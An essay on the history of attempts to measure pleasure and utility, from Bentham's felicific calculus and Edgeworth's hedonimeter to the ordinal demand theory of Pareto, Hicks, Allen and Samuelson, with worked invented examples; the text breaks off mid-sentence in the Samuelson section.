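A pleasure of intensity 3 that lasts 10 moments, has an even chance of happening and comes at once is worth 3 × 10 × ½ × 1 = 15. If a pleasure extended to several people, Bentham multiplied its value by their number.

Multiplying intensity by duration requires measuring intensity on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. A pleasure of intensity 5 lasting 2 moments has a value of 10, and one of intensity 1 lasting 8 moments has a value of 8, so the strong, short pleasure is worth more. If the zero were arbitrary, one could add 1 to both intensities. The values would then be 12 and 16, and the weak, long pleasure would be worth more.

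Bentham had a zero, the state of feeling nothing, and a unit, the faintest pleasure. But he had no method for establishing that some pleasure is five times as intense as the faintest one. He wrote only that higher numbers may represent pleasures that people perceive as more intense, which yields just an ordinal scale.

### The procedure for a law that affects three people

Suppose a town is considering a ban on hammering after nine at night. The ban would affect a smith, his neighbour, and a carter who has his horses shod late. The numbers in the table are invented. Intensity is measured in multiples of the faintest pleasure or pain, and duration in some convenient unit of time.

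| Person | Effect of the ban | Intensity | Duration | Certainty | Proximity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Free evenings | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | +20 |
| Smith | Lost earnings | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | −50 |
| Smith | Better health later | 2 | 20 | ½ | ½ | +10 |
| Smith | Customers who leave for good | 4 | 20 | ¼ | ½ | −10 |
| Neighbour | Quiet nights | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | +40 |
| Neighbour | Better work later | 2 | 20 | ½ | ½ | +10 |
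| Carter | Waiting until morning | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | −15 |

Bentham's procedure has six steps. In the first two, the lawmaker takes one of the people whom the law affects most directly, here the smith, and values the pleasures (+20) and pains (−50) that it gives him at first. In the third and fourth, the lawmaker values the pleasures and pains that come afterwards (+10 and −10). Fecundity and purity have no separate columns because these two steps already count the later effects. In the fifth step, the lawmaker adds up the smith's values and gets a balance of −30.

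The sixth step is to repeat the process for everyone else and combine the results. The neighbour's balance is +50 and the carter's is −15. The good balances total 50 and the bad ones 45, so the ban is good on the whole, by 5.

To do this for a real town, the lawmaker would need a different source for each column. Clocks and account books would help with duration, though someone would still have to predict how long the smith will mind losing the money. Records from towns with similar bans might show how often customers leave for good. A calendar gives the delay before the smith's health improves, but turning a delay of six months into a fraction such as ½ requires a rule, and Bentham didn't supply one. For extent, someone would have to decide whether to include the smith's apprentice and the carter's customers, then count the people affected.

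Intensity has no such source. Only the smith feels his loss, and he cannot count how many times stronger it is than the faintest pain. The result depends heavily on this number. If the intensity were 6 instead of 5, his balance would be −40 and the ban would be bad by 5. The calculation also assumes that one unit of the smith's pain is as large as one unit of his neighbour's.

### Bentham's reservations and the price of land

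Bentham thought people should keep the procedure in view, and that the closer they came to following it, the more exact their reasoning would be. He did not expect anyone to follow it strictly before every moral judgment, law or court ruling. The sixth step would make reasoning more exact by keeping people from forgetting the carter. It is less clear that the arithmetic would, since multiplying a guess about intensity by three other numbers does not improve the guess.

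Bentham also denied that the theory was new. He argued that people already reason this way wherever they see their own interest clearly, as when they value land. An estate, he wrote, is valuable because of the pleasures its owner can get from it and the pains it lets him avoid, and everyone agrees that it is worth more if he will hold it longer, is surer of getting it or will get it sooner.

But Bentham added that nobody who prices land considers the intensity, fecundity or purity of those pleasures, because these depend on what each owner will do with it. So the example supports three of his seven circumstances, which people could already express in years and odds, but provides no evidence that anyone estimates intensity.

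### Money as a measure of pleasure

In his manuscripts of about 1782, Bentham tried to solve this problem with money. He reasoned that a lawmaker cannot give people pleasure directly, only the things they use to obtain it, and that money buys most of these.

Bentham began with the pleasure that money brings, which he claimed is proportional to the sum when the sum is small. He knew this fails for large sums. If one guinea gives a man one degree of pleasure, a million guineas will not give him a million degrees, and perhaps not even fifty. Bernoulli had proposed a definite curve relating money to pleasure, but Bentham thought nothing could be more indeterminate than that relation. He kept the proportion for small sums because he thought it nearer the truth than any other ratio anyone could name. To check this, he would have needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on money.

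Bentham next extended the measure to pleasures and pains that money does not cause. He counted two pleasures as equal if a man would as soon have one as the other. Therefore, if a man says he would pay at most five pounds for a pleasure and at most five pounds to escape a pain, the pleasure and the pain are equivalent for him. Bentham imagined having a crown, or five shillings, in his pocket and hesitating between buying a bottle of claret for himself and food for a starving family. As long as he hesitated, each pleasure was worth exactly five shillings to him.

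Someone could carry out this method, unlike the scale of intensities. It also changes what the number measures, from how much a man feels to what he is prepared to choose. His answer of five pounds would be the same whether he felt a great deal or hardly anything.

The method does not make different people's answers comparable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the neighbour, who is rich, would pay 20 shillings for quiet nights, while the smith, who is poor, would accept the ban for 15. In shillings, the ban does more good than harm. But if a shilling matters twice as much to the smith as to his neighbour, the smith's loss is equivalent to 30 of the neighbour's shillings, and the ban does more harm than good. Bentham accepted that the same sum gives some people more pleasure than others, but he had no way to find out how much more.

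Bentham compared money to the thermometer and the barometer, and told anyone dissatisfied with its accuracy to find a better instrument or "bid adieu to Politics and Morals". Elsewhere he was more doubtful. *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) cites a manuscript in which he wrote that money has parts that people can count, but pleasure and pain do not. He also thought that money might not be able to measure the pain of a damaged reputation. The article concludes that Bentham was committed to calculation although he knew that a lawmaker has only indirect access to what people feel.

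### Adding one person's happiness to another's

Bentham also had doubts about the sixth step. In *Jeremy Bentham* (2011), the economist Ken Binmore quotes him as writing that one man's happiness will never be another's, so "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Binmore took these words from books by John Dinwiddy and Mary Mack. Binmore also reports, without a separate reference, that Bentham called adding happiness a "fictitious postulatum", an assumption that is not literally true.

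Binmore compares the difficulty to reading thermometers in two rooms without knowing whether both are marked in the same kind of degrees. That is one problem with the sum, but the remark about fruit raises another. Even if the smith and his neighbour felt pain and pleasure in identical units, nobody would experience the total of +5. The neighbour would sleep better and the smith would be poorer. A common unit would make the addition possible without showing why a gain to one man makes up for a loss to another. (John Harsanyi later offered an argument for adding utilities, which Bentham did not have.)

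Bentham still added different people's happiness together, and he sometimes reached a conclusion without any measurements. Like Bernoulli, he held that wealth has diminishing marginal utility. So if one person has 300 guineas and another has 100, moving a guinea from the richer to the poorer should increase their total happiness, as should each further transfer until they have equal amounts. He therefore argued that more equal distributions produce more happiness, as long as property remains secure.

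The argument needs no figures for happiness, but it assumes that both people get the same happiness from the same wealth. Bentham knew this, and in a French draft quoted in *Bentham on Mensuration* he set aside every individual difference except fortune, because such differences are inscrutable and taking them into account would make any general statement impossible. Bernoulli had made a similar simplification when he gave everyone the same curve.

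Baujard (2010), in *Collective interest vs. individual interest in Bentham's Felicific Calculus*, finds two ideas in the claim that only individual utilities count. One is that they are the data from which a lawmaker calculates the good of the community. The other is that the community does best exactly when each individual does. These can conflict, as in the smith's case. His loss is included in the calculation, which comes out against his hammering at night, but he would be better off if he continued. Bentham's usual remedy was to change people's incentives by law, for example with a fine large enough that the smith would do best to stop. Baujard concludes that a consistent follower of Bentham's doctrine should put fairness before the total good, although chapter IV itself has no step for fairness.

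### Mill's objection about quality

In *Bentham's felicific calculus* (1918), the American economist Wesley Mitchell identified three assumptions behind the procedure: that the happiness of different people can be added together, that numbers can represent the intensity of a feeling, and that money can serve as a common denominator for feelings of different kinds. Bentham himself had expressed doubts about the first and third, and for the second he had only the rule that stronger feelings get higher numbers.

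John Stuart Mill challenged the idea of a common denominator in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that people consider quality as well as quantity when they value anything else, so it would be absurd to value pleasures by quantity alone. Under the test he proposed, one pleasure is superior in quality to another if people who know both well prefer it so strongly that they would not give it up for any quantity of the other.

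A preference that no amount of another pleasure can outweigh is a serious problem for Bentham's arithmetic. Suppose a woman would not give up reading philosophy for any amount of wine. If each glass of wine adds the same positive value, enough glasses must eventually be worth more than the reading, whatever finite value the reading has. To represent her preference, one would have to give the reading an infinite value, which causes the same trouble as salvation did in the *Port-Royal Logic*, or give up using a single sum. A defender of Bentham could reply that wine soon stops adding pleasure, so her refusal shows only that the total pleasure from wine has a limit. Mill asked only about quantities of a pleasure that a person's nature is capable of enjoying, so his test cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

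G. E. Moore accused Mill of inconsistency, because anyone who cares about the quality of pleasures seems to value something besides pleasure. Vergara (2011), in *Bentham and Mill on the "Quality" of Pleasures*, answers that pleasures of different quality may simply be different in kind, like water and wine, and that one kind can be more pleasant than another. He adds that a calm feeling may be more pleasant than an intense one of the same length. If "intensity" means the strength of a sensation, a higher number for intensity does not always mean a more pleasant feeling. If it means everything except duration that makes a feeling pleasant, it includes quality, and the lawmaker still needs a way to measure intensity.

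Vergara also argues that Bentham was less crude than his reputation suggests. Moore and many others credited him with the maxim that "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry" (push-pin was a simple game). Bentham actually wrote that, prejudice aside, the game is as valuable as music and poetry, and more valuable than either if it gives more pleasure. He noted that everybody can play it, while only a few people enjoy poetry. He was therefore asking which pastime does more for society, whereas Mill was asking which pleasure is better for the person who has it.

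Vergara is right about the quotation, but his other evidence is weaker. He points out that Bentham avoided the word "quantity" in chapter IV and later listed "quality" among the features of a punishment, because some punishments are particularly good at reforming certain offenders. That sense of "quality" concerns how a punishment changes behaviour. It does not make one pleasure worth more than another of the same intensity and duration, which was Mill's point. Bentham also wrote freely about the "quantity of a pleasure" in the manuscripts that Halevy printed.

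### Whether Bentham measured anything

None of this measures pleasure, since the man who would pay five pounds and the choice between claret and charity are both imaginary. Mitchell thought the system worked as a way to classify consequences, not as a precise calculation. The classification can still settle some cases. If two punishments deter equally well, and one is shorter and otherwise no worse, a lawmaker can choose the shorter one without giving either a number. But the list of circumstances doesn't settle the case of the smith, where one person's gain has to outweigh another's loss.

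Bentham came closest to a usable measure when he considered how to convert a fine into time in prison. In *The Rationale of Punishment*, a book that his editor Étienne Dumont assembled from his papers, he based the rate on the offender's average daily earnings. A labourer who earned two shillings a day would serve ten days in place of a fine of twenty shillings. The rule was practical because a court could find out what he earned, but it did not measure how much he would suffer in prison. Two labourers on the same wage would serve the same ten days even if one of them could hardly bear to be locked up, although Bentham had warned that punishments that are nominally the same are not really the same for everyone.

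## Edgeworth's unit of pleasure (1881)

Bentham had no way to measure how intense a pleasure is. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest increases in pleasure that a person can notice. Each would count as one unit, equal for every person and every kind of pleasure. He took this unit from German experimental psychology and applied it to the pleasures that the economist William Stanley Jevons had used to explain prices.

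### Fechner's unit of sensation

In 1834 Ernst Weber asked how much a stimulus has to change before a person notices. Someone guessing which of two nearly equal weights is heavier will be right about half the time, and more often as the difference grows. Psychologists typically define the just noticeable difference as the difference at which she is right 75% of the time. Weber's law is that this difference is proportional to the weight she starts with. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, describe the law as a rather good first approximation.

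Suppose she needs 2% more weight to notice a change. Starting from 100 grams, she first notices a difference at 102 grams, but starting from 1,000 grams she notices none until 1,020. After *n* such steps from a starting weight *S₀*, the weight is

*S = S₀ × 1.02ⁿ*, and so *n = log(S / S₀) / log 1.02*.

It takes about 35 steps to go from 100 grams to 200, and another 35 to go from 200 to 400.

In 1860 Gustav Fechner treated every just noticeable difference as an equal addition to the sensation. The number of these steps then measures the strength of the sensation, which grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, as utility grew with the logarithm of wealth in Bernoulli's formula. Weber's law is about which weights people can tell apart, so an experimenter can test it. Fechner's law also requires all the steps to feel equally large, which Weber's experiments did not show. According to Dzhafarov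 and Colonius, critics have accused Fechner ever since of confused thinking about just noticeable differences and of faulty mathematics. They think the critics misread him, but blame much of the misreading on his terminology.

### Jevons and other people's minds

In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), Jevons explained value in terms of indefinitely small amounts of pleasure and pain. His "degree of utility" is the utility that a little more of something adds, not the utility of the whole supply. Someone with plenty of bread and little meat will exchange bread for meat as long as the extra meat adds more pleasure than the bread she gives up. Jevons can explain her trades by comparing her own pleasures with each other, without comparing them with those of the person she trades with.

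Jevons thought nobody could make that second comparison. In a passage that Levy and Peart (2016) quote, he wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that if the difference ran equally in all directions, nobody would ever discover it. If all of a buyer's pleasures and pains were a thousand times stronger, she would still make the same trades. He concluded that every mind is "inscrutable to every other mind".

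A reviewer in the *Saturday Review* doubted that Jevons could measure even one person's pleasures. The reviewer argued that Jevons could use mathematics only if he could say that the pleasure of eating a beefsteak is to that of drinking a glass of beer as five to four. Edgeworth answered that mathematicians often reason about quantities when they know only that one is greater than another. But he admitted that a science of pleasure still lacked "the first condition of calculation, a unit".

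Moscati (2010), in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras really cardinalists?*, finds that what he calls the classical understanding of measurement dominated economics and other disciplines between 1870 and 1914. On this understanding, measuring something means finding how many times it contains a unit. He also finds that Jevons's thinking about utility had almost no direct connection with the debates on measurement outside economics. Edgeworth did draw on those debates. His notes cite Fechner and the psychologists Wilhelm Wundt and Joseph Delboeuf, and Chaigneau, in *Edgeworth versus Fisher on utility measurement*, describes him as arguing for Fechner's method.

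### The just perceivable increment

Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), an article that he reprinted in the book, defined the greatest happiness as the greatest possible value of

∫∫∫ *dn dt dp*,

where *dn* stands for a being that can feel, *dt* for an instant of time and *dp* for a just perceivable increment of pleasure. To find the total, one counts how many increments above zero each person's pleasure stands at each moment, then adds these numbers over all moments and all people. Edgeworth remarked that a census can supply the number of people and a clock the time, so only intensity presents peculiar difficulties.

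Suppose a song raises one person's pleasure six increments above zero for ten minutes, and a cake raises another person's three increments above zero for twenty minutes. Each pleasure amounts to 60 increment-minutes, so they are equally worth producing. Edgeworth's general rule was that a pleasure *n* times as many increments above zero as another counts as much as the smaller one enjoyed by *n* times as many people, or for *n* times as long.

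Bentham had started from the same unit, the faintest noticeable pleasure, but could not count in it. For Edgeworth, a pleasure five noticeable steps above zero is five times as intense as the faintest one. The unit of a ratio scale can be changed freely, but this unit is fixed. A pleasure six steps above zero cannot be rescored as sixty, so the scores of different people can be added together.

Edgeworth also differed from Bentham on the timing of pleasures. He regarded preferring earlier pleasures, for reasons other than uncertainty about the future, as a flaw that evolution had not yet removed.

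### The hedonimeter

To make the idea precise, Edgeworth asked readers to imagine a "psychophysical machine", which he called a hedonimeter, that continually registers how much pleasure a person feels. Its index fluctuates with the person's emotions, staying near zero for hours and sometimes rising sharply. A photographic apparatus records the index's height on a moving surface as a curve. The area between the curve and the zero line is the person's happiness over that period, and adding everyone's areas gives total happiness.

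Edgeworth worried that a minute might contain more feeling for one person than for another, or for the same person on different days. In his example, one state is three increments above zero and another is two, and feelings pass twice as fast in the first. Multiplying intensity by speed gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the first state and 2 × 1 = 2 for the second. He thought a person could just as well judge the two states at six and two directly. Such judgments would be vague, but perhaps no vaguer than an examiner's marks.

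Edgeworth proposed the hedonimeter partly in reply to Jevons. He argued that comparing one's own pleasures raises as many difficulties, of the same sort, as comparing them with other people's, so anyone who accepts the first comparison should accept the second. But a woman who has heard the song and eaten the cake can choose which to have again, and her choice is some check on her estimate. Comparisons between people lack this check, because nobody can choose in this way between her own pleasure and her neighbour's.

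To estimate other people's pleasures, Edgeworth relied on a rule from the psychologist Alexander Bain that the same outward signs indicate the same inner states. He granted that this is less certain than introspection, but thought that more observations would make up for the uncertainty, as they do with a poor instrument. Averaging reduces errors that fall in both directions, but it would not help if the members of some group habitually hid their feelings, because every observation of them would then be too low.

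### Who should receive more

Bentham had recommended distributing wealth equally, assuming that everyone gets the same happiness from the same amount. Edgeworth dropped that assumption. He compared society to a set of engines that differ in efficiency and asked how to divide the fuel among them to get the most energy. In his terms, one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if she gets more pleasure from any given amount of wealth and also from any given addition to it.

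Edgeworth kept the assumption of diminishing marginal utility. He cited everyday experience, observing that pleasure does not grow in proportion to the glitter of one's furniture. He also cited psychologists' proposed formulas relating sensation to stimulus, in all of which sensation grows more and more slowly as the stimulus increases.

Suppose six shillings are to be divided between Anna and Ben, and Anna has twice Ben's capacity for pleasure. The numbers are invented and show how much pleasure each further shilling adds.

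| Shilling received | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 8 | 4 |
| Third | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 2 |

Total pleasure is greatest when each shilling goes to whoever will gain more from it. The first three go to Anna, the next to Ben, and then they get one each. Anna ends up with four shillings and 28 increments, and Ben with two shillings and 9 increments, for a total of 37. An equal division would give them 24 and 12, or 36 in total. The person who is better at enjoying money therefore receives more of it and ends up happier still. Edgeworth accepted both results, but made an exception for famine. He thought even people of unequal capacity should then get equal shares, because no amount of refined pleasure can outweigh extreme privation.

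He applied this argument to actual groups of people, writing that supposed differences of capacity gave a utilitarian ground for the privileges of "civilised above savage, of birth, of talent, and of the male sex". He preferred a system that gave extra votes to people with more capacity for happiness to one of equal suffrage. He also deduced that, to benefit later generations, people above a certain level of capacity should have as many children as possible and those below it none. He said that such rules were very abstract and would need modifying in practice.

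Edgeworth had not counted anyone's increments of pleasure. He reasoned that higher pleasures seem to be the most pleasurable, so people who are apt to enjoy them probably have more capacity for pleasure, and that this capacity seems to rise with evolution. He admitted that some applications depended on "supposed, rather than ascertained" differences. Still, he wanted people to be very cautious about counting every man and woman as one until a science of hedonimetry existed. Since he had no measurements either way, he could equally have urged caution about privilege.

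William Thompson had already objected that differences in capacity are artificial, because education produces them. If so, giving less to those with less capacity would punish them for having been poor. Edgeworth replied that new knowledge about heredity had made this objection hard to maintain. The economist Amartya Sen later raised a different problem that would remain even if a hedonimeter existed. If a disabled man gets half as much happiness as someone else from any income, maximising total happiness means giving him the smaller income, although he is already worse off.

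Argenziano and Gilboa defend Edgeworth's unit but use it to reach the opposite result. In their example, two professors want the one parking space beside their building, and parking anywhere else means climbing three steps. The professor who can walk may not even notice the steps, but the one who uses a wheelchair certainly will. The space is therefore worth more noticeable increments to him, so he should get it. Edgeworth's arithmetic, which they share, favours disadvantaged people when hardship makes them notice more, as with the steps, and harms them when hardship dulls what they feel.

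### Whether equally noticeable increments are equally large

Everything above depends on treating all just perceivable increments of pleasure as equal. Edgeworth called this a first principle "incapable of proof", but he still argued for it. If a person prefers one such increment to another, he reasoned, it must be because the preferred one gives more pleasure. It must then consist of at least two increments, which contradicts the assumption that it was just perceivable.

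The last step doesn't follow. An increment of pleasure is just perceivable if a person can barely tell the level above it from the level below, but two such increments at different points on the scale may differ in size. With weights, a step from 100 grams to 102 is as hard to notice as one from 1,000 to 1,020, though the second is ten times larger in grams. Edgeworth saw this difficulty and conceded that physicists do not use the smallest noticeable difference as a unit. He replied, with some hesitation, that what matters for pleasure is how large a difference feels.

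Later evidence about sensation counts against him even there. Argenziano and Gilboa report that psychologists now think Stevens's power law describes the strength of sensations better than Fechner's logarithm does. Under a power law, the sensation is proportional to the stimulus raised to some fixed power, so a 2% increase in weight always increases the sensation by the same percentage. The step at 1,000 grams therefore adds more sensation than the step at 100 grams, although both are just noticeable. Psychologists obtained the power law largely by asking people to put numbers on their sensations, so anyone who distrusts such numbers may distrust this evidence too. But the power law does show that Weber's law can hold while the steps are unequal.

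Edgeworth also compared his principle to the rule in probability theory that cases count as equally likely when nobody has a reason to favour one of them. A gambler can test the assumption that the six faces of a die are equally likely by throwing it a thousand times, but nobody has a comparable test for increments of pleasure.

The comparison between people needs a further assumption. Suppose Anna can distinguish 100 levels between no pleasure and her greatest pleasure, and Ben can distinguish 50. For Edgeworth, Anna's greatest pleasure is twice as large. It is also possible that their greatest pleasures are equally large and that Anna merely notices finer differences, as a ruler marked in half-centimetres has twice as many marks as one of the same length marked in centimetres. Jevons's case remains too. If everything Anna feels is a thousand times stronger, including the smallest change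 she can notice, her count of increments is unchanged. (In the 1920s the psychologist L. L. Thurstone also made a unit out of people's errors in telling things apart, though he used it to place items on a scale.)

Argenziano and Gilboa try to derive the equality of increments from a weaker condition. They suppose that society, like each person, has preferences with a threshold below which differences don't register. If a change affects only what one person has, society should prefer it exactly when that person does. They prove that, for allocations that differ by whole numbers of noticeable steps, society must then rank them by

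*u₀ = c + u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + uₙ/δₙ*,

where *uᵢ* is person *i*'s utility, *δᵢ* is the smallest difference in utility that she notices, and *c* is a constant. Dividing by *δᵢ* converts her utility into a number of noticeable steps, so the formula adds up steps, as Edgeworth did.

Their condition is stronger than it looks, because it requires society to be exactly as sensitive to each change as the person it affects. Since society has a single threshold, a step that Anna barely notices must count for as much as one that Ben barely notices. Anyone who suspects that Anna simply notices finer differences than Ben has a reason to reject the condition.

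### What anyone measured

Weber and his successors measured which weights and other stimuli people can tell apart. Edgeworth cited Wundt as having shown that Fechner's method could also measure the pleasures of the senses. He accepted the utilitarians' view that these pleasures can be measured on the same scale as all others, and did no experiments of his own. In an 1881 review, Jevons called the book very remarkable and was surprised at how fearlessly Edgeworth applied mathematical physics to pleasure.

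Edgeworth thought his theory could be used before the machine existed. People cannot count units of pleasure, he wrote, but they seem able to observe that there is more in one place and less in another, "and that is enough". Such observations are enough to judge a change that makes everyone happier. But when Anna gains and Ben loses, someone has to judge whether her gain is larger than his loss, and Edgeworth had wanted a unit to make that judgment.

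*Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility* (Colander, 2007) reports that Edgeworth expected progress in "physio-psychology" to make the hedonimeter possible, but that nobody carried his approach through and economists abandoned attempts to measure utility in the 1930s.

Psychologists later revived Edgeworth's aim with experience sampling, in which they signal people at intervals during an ordinary day and ask how they feel at that moment. The answers roughly trace the hedonimeter's curve, but they are ratings rather than counts of noticeable steps, so one person's seven out of ten may be another's five. Kahneman and Riis (2005), in *Living, and thinking about it*, suggested that a physiological measure could replace the ratings. Their best candidate was the difference in electrical activity between the two sides of the front of the brain, which tracks the balance of good and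 bad feelings. No portable instrument existed yet, but they thought one was technically feasible. With one, researchers would still have to establish how much feeling a given signal represents in each person.

Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, look for a scale of pleasure that uses lengths of time where von Neumann and Morgenstern used chances. Roughly, if a person judges that half an hour at her best followed by half an hour at her worst is exactly as good as an hour of some middling feeling, that feeling lies halfway between her best and her worst. This method doesn't assume that noticeable steps are equal, but it does assume that the value of an hour is the sum of the values of its moments, regardless of their order. Like any interval scale, it could not show whether Anna's best hour was better than Ben's.

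## Economists give up measuring pleasure: Pareto to Samuelson (1892–1938)

Nobody built Edgeworth's hedonimeter, but economists found that they didn't need it. To explain what a person buys at given prices, they only needed to know how that person ranks combinations of goods. Between 1892 and 1934 they rebuilt the theory of demand on these rankings, an approach called ordinalism. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed dropping even the rankings and starting from purchases.

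### Fisher defines utility by desire

Irving Fisher argued in his Yale doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices* (1892), that economists should not build a theory of psychology. Jevons had treated utility as pleasure, which implies that the last dollar a woman spends on sugar gives her as much pleasure as the last dollar she spends at the dentist. Fisher accepted this as an empty definition, but warned against mistaking it for a discovery about feelings or connecting it, as Edgeworth had, with the mathematics of sensation. He started from the postulate "Each individual acts as he desires", and left it to psychologists to decide whether pleasure, duty or fear lay behind the desire.

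Fisher still wanted to define when one utility is half another. Suppose a man uses a hundred loaves a year and values the hundredth as much as a certain small amount of extra oil. With 150 loaves and the same supply of oil, he might value the last loaf only as much as half that much extra oil. Fisher would then say that the 150th loaf has half the utility of the hundredth.

This uses oil as a yardstick for bread, so it works only if the man's desire for oil doesn't depend on how much bread he has. Otherwise the unit changes between the two measurements. Fisher knew he needed this assumption. He also saw that prices could be explained without the measurement. As the British economists Hicks and Allen later noted in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (1934), he pointed out that market equilibrium depends only on which exchanges would leave a person neither better nor worse off.

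### Pareto starts from indifference curves

Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who taught in Lausanne, replaced "utility" with his own word, "ophelimity", because things that satisfy a desire, such as morphine for an addict, may do the person no good. According to Mornati's *Vilfredo Pareto* (2020), Pareto wrote to the economist Maffeo Pantaleoni in December 1898 that he had found a way round the impossibility of measuring ophelimity. A person knows whether moving from one combination of goods to another makes him better off, even if he can't tell by how much. Any function that rises whenever ophelimity rises would therefore describe his preferences equally well.

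Pareto then stopped using pleasure as his starting point. An indifference curve joins the combinations of two goods that a person finds equally good. Edgeworth, who invented these curves, had derived them from amounts of pleasure, but Pareto took the curves as his data. He thought one could obtain them by asking a person which combinations are the same to him, without asking why. In his invented example, a man with a kilogram each of bread and wine would be just as happy with 0.8 kilograms of bread and 1.4 of wine. Pareto numbered the curves in order of preference, but otherwise chose the numbers arbitrarily. In *Pareto's Contribution to Utility Theory*, Cirillo quotes Pareto's remark that "the individual may even disappear, provided he leaves us this photo of his tastes".

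Pareto's "photograph" of a man's tastes would be accurate only near his usual purchases. Pareto thought that a lady who wears diamonds could say how many fewer she would buy if they cost a little more, but that a peasant woman who had never seen one could only guess how many she would buy if she were a millionaire.

*Ordinal Utility*, a chapter on the history of these ideas, reports that Franz Čuhel and Ludwig von Mises reached a similar position in Austria between 1907 and 1912, independently of Pareto. Hicks and Allen took theirs directly from him.

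### Three utility functions for one shopper

Suppose a shopper has 12 francs to spend on bread at 1 franc a loaf and wine at 2 francs a bottle. Her utility from *x* loaves and *y* bottles is *xy*. The table shows some combinations that cost exactly 12 francs, with the natural logarithm and the square of her utility.

| Loaves | Bottles | *xy* | log(*xy*) | (*xy*)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2.30 | 100 |
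| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2.77 | 256 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 2.89 | 324 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 2.77 | 256 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.30 | 100 |

In all three columns, four loaves and four bottles tie with eight loaves and two bottles, so the two combinations lie on the same indifference curve. Her best choice in every column is six loaves and three bottles. Taking the logarithm or the square of positive numbers never changes their order, so it cannot change which combinations tie or which one ranks highest.

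The rate at which she would trade one good for the other is also the same under all three functions. For a small loss of bread, the wine that would just make up for it is *y/x* bottles per loaf. At six loaves and three bottles this is half a bottle, which is what the price of a loaf will buy. If it were less, she could gain by buying less bread and more wine.

But the three functions differ in how much utility another loaf adds. Under *xy*, each small addition of bread adds utility at the rate *y*, however much bread she already has. Under the logarithm the rate is 1/*x*, which falls as she gets more bread, and under the square it is 2*xy*², which rises. Bernoulli and Edgeworth had both relied on diminishing marginal utility, but of the three functions only the logarithm has it. All three imply the same purchases, so what she buys can't show which is right, though her choices between gambles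 might.

Using his yardstick, Fisher would have picked the logarithm, because it is the only one of the three under which the utility of more bread doesn't depend on how much wine she has. She buys the same things in every case, so the choice would have come from his assumption that the two utilities are independent.

### Robbins on comparing people

Economists cannot tell from each person's ranking of options whether one person gains more than another loses. The London economist Robbins (1932) argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* that no scientific method could determine this.

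If two economists disagree about whether a man prefers one thing to another at certain prices, they can ask him or watch what he buys. In his second edition of 1935, Robbins imagined them disagreeing instead about how much satisfaction one man gets from £1,000 a year and another from £2,000. Asking the men doesn't help, because each may say that he gets more from his last pound than the other does. A blood test doesn't help either, because it doesn't measure satisfaction.

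Robbins concluded that diminishing marginal utility does not support Bentham's argument that moving money from rich to poor increases total satisfaction. It also does not show that a graduated income tax does less harm than charging everyone the same sum. He imagined a visitor who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. Edgeworth had believed something similar about the privileged classes of his own society. Robbins found such views hateful, but thought that nobody could disprove them or prove that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. He accepted equal capacity as a convenient assumption and believed that modern societies which rejected it would be unstable, but he objected to presenting it as a scientific fact.

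Robbins supported this claim by observing that people make different assumptions about each other's satisfactions at different times and places. That is weak evidence, because people have also disagreed about matters of fact, such as the shape of the earth. His better argument is that nobody could name a test for comparing two people's satisfactions. Roy Harrod replied in 1938 that if economists applied Robbins's view strictly, they could recommend almost nothing, since nearly every policy harms someone. Robbins answered, in a comment reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), that their disagreement made very little practical difference. Colander explains in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?* that Robbins wanted to keep value judgments out of economic science but thought that policy advice had to include them.

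### Hicks and Allen rebuild the theory of demand

Pareto never removed from his earlier work everything that depended on measurable utility. In 1934, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen went through the main concepts of demand theory and replaced those that depended on the particular numbers assigned to utility.

They replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that would just compensate a person for losing a little of another, such as the half bottle in the example above. They replaced diminishing marginal utility with the principle that this rate rises as a person gives up more of the second good. Starting from eight loaves and two bottles, the shopper needs two more bottles to make up for losing four loaves, and then four more to make up for losing another two. The rising rate is a property of her indifference curve, so it holds under every numbering.

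Edgeworth and Pareto had called two goods complementary if having more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if it lowers it. Hicks and Allen rejected this definition because the classification can depend on which utility numbers are used to represent the same preferences. If *x* and *y* are the quantities of bread and wine, the utility functions *xy*, log(*xy*) and −1/(*xy*) all rank combinations in the same order, but the goods are complementary under the first, neither under the second, and competitive under the third.

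Benjamin Moll's *About John Hicks* credits Hicks and Allen with the modern way of explaining what happens when a price changes. If bread goes up from 1 franc to 4, the shopper with 12 francs buys one and a half loaves instead of six, and still buys three bottles of wine. She buys less bread partly because it is more expensive relative to wine and partly because she is poorer. To separate the two effects, we can work out how much money would just return her to her old indifference curve. She would need 24 francs in all, and would buy three loaves and six bottles. The fall from six loaves to three is the substitution effect, and the fall from three to one and a half is the income effect. The calculation uses her indifference curves and the prices, and doesn't require measuring how much utility she lost. The Russian economist Eugen Slutsky had published a related analysis in 1915, but Baumol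 (1972), in *John R. Hicks' Contribution to Economics*, thinks Hicks and Allen did not know of it.

### Samuelson starts from purchases

Hicks and Allen still assumed that people have preferences in their heads. In 1938, Samuelson proposed to "start anew" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and drop the last traces of utility. An observer would record only the prices a person faced and what she bought.

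Samuelson required her purchases to be consistent. If she buys one combination of goods when she could have afforded another, she must never buy the second when she could afford the first. Write *x₁* for what she buys at prices *p₁*, *x₂* for a different combination that she buys at prices *p₂*, and *p·x* for the cost of a combination. The condition is that

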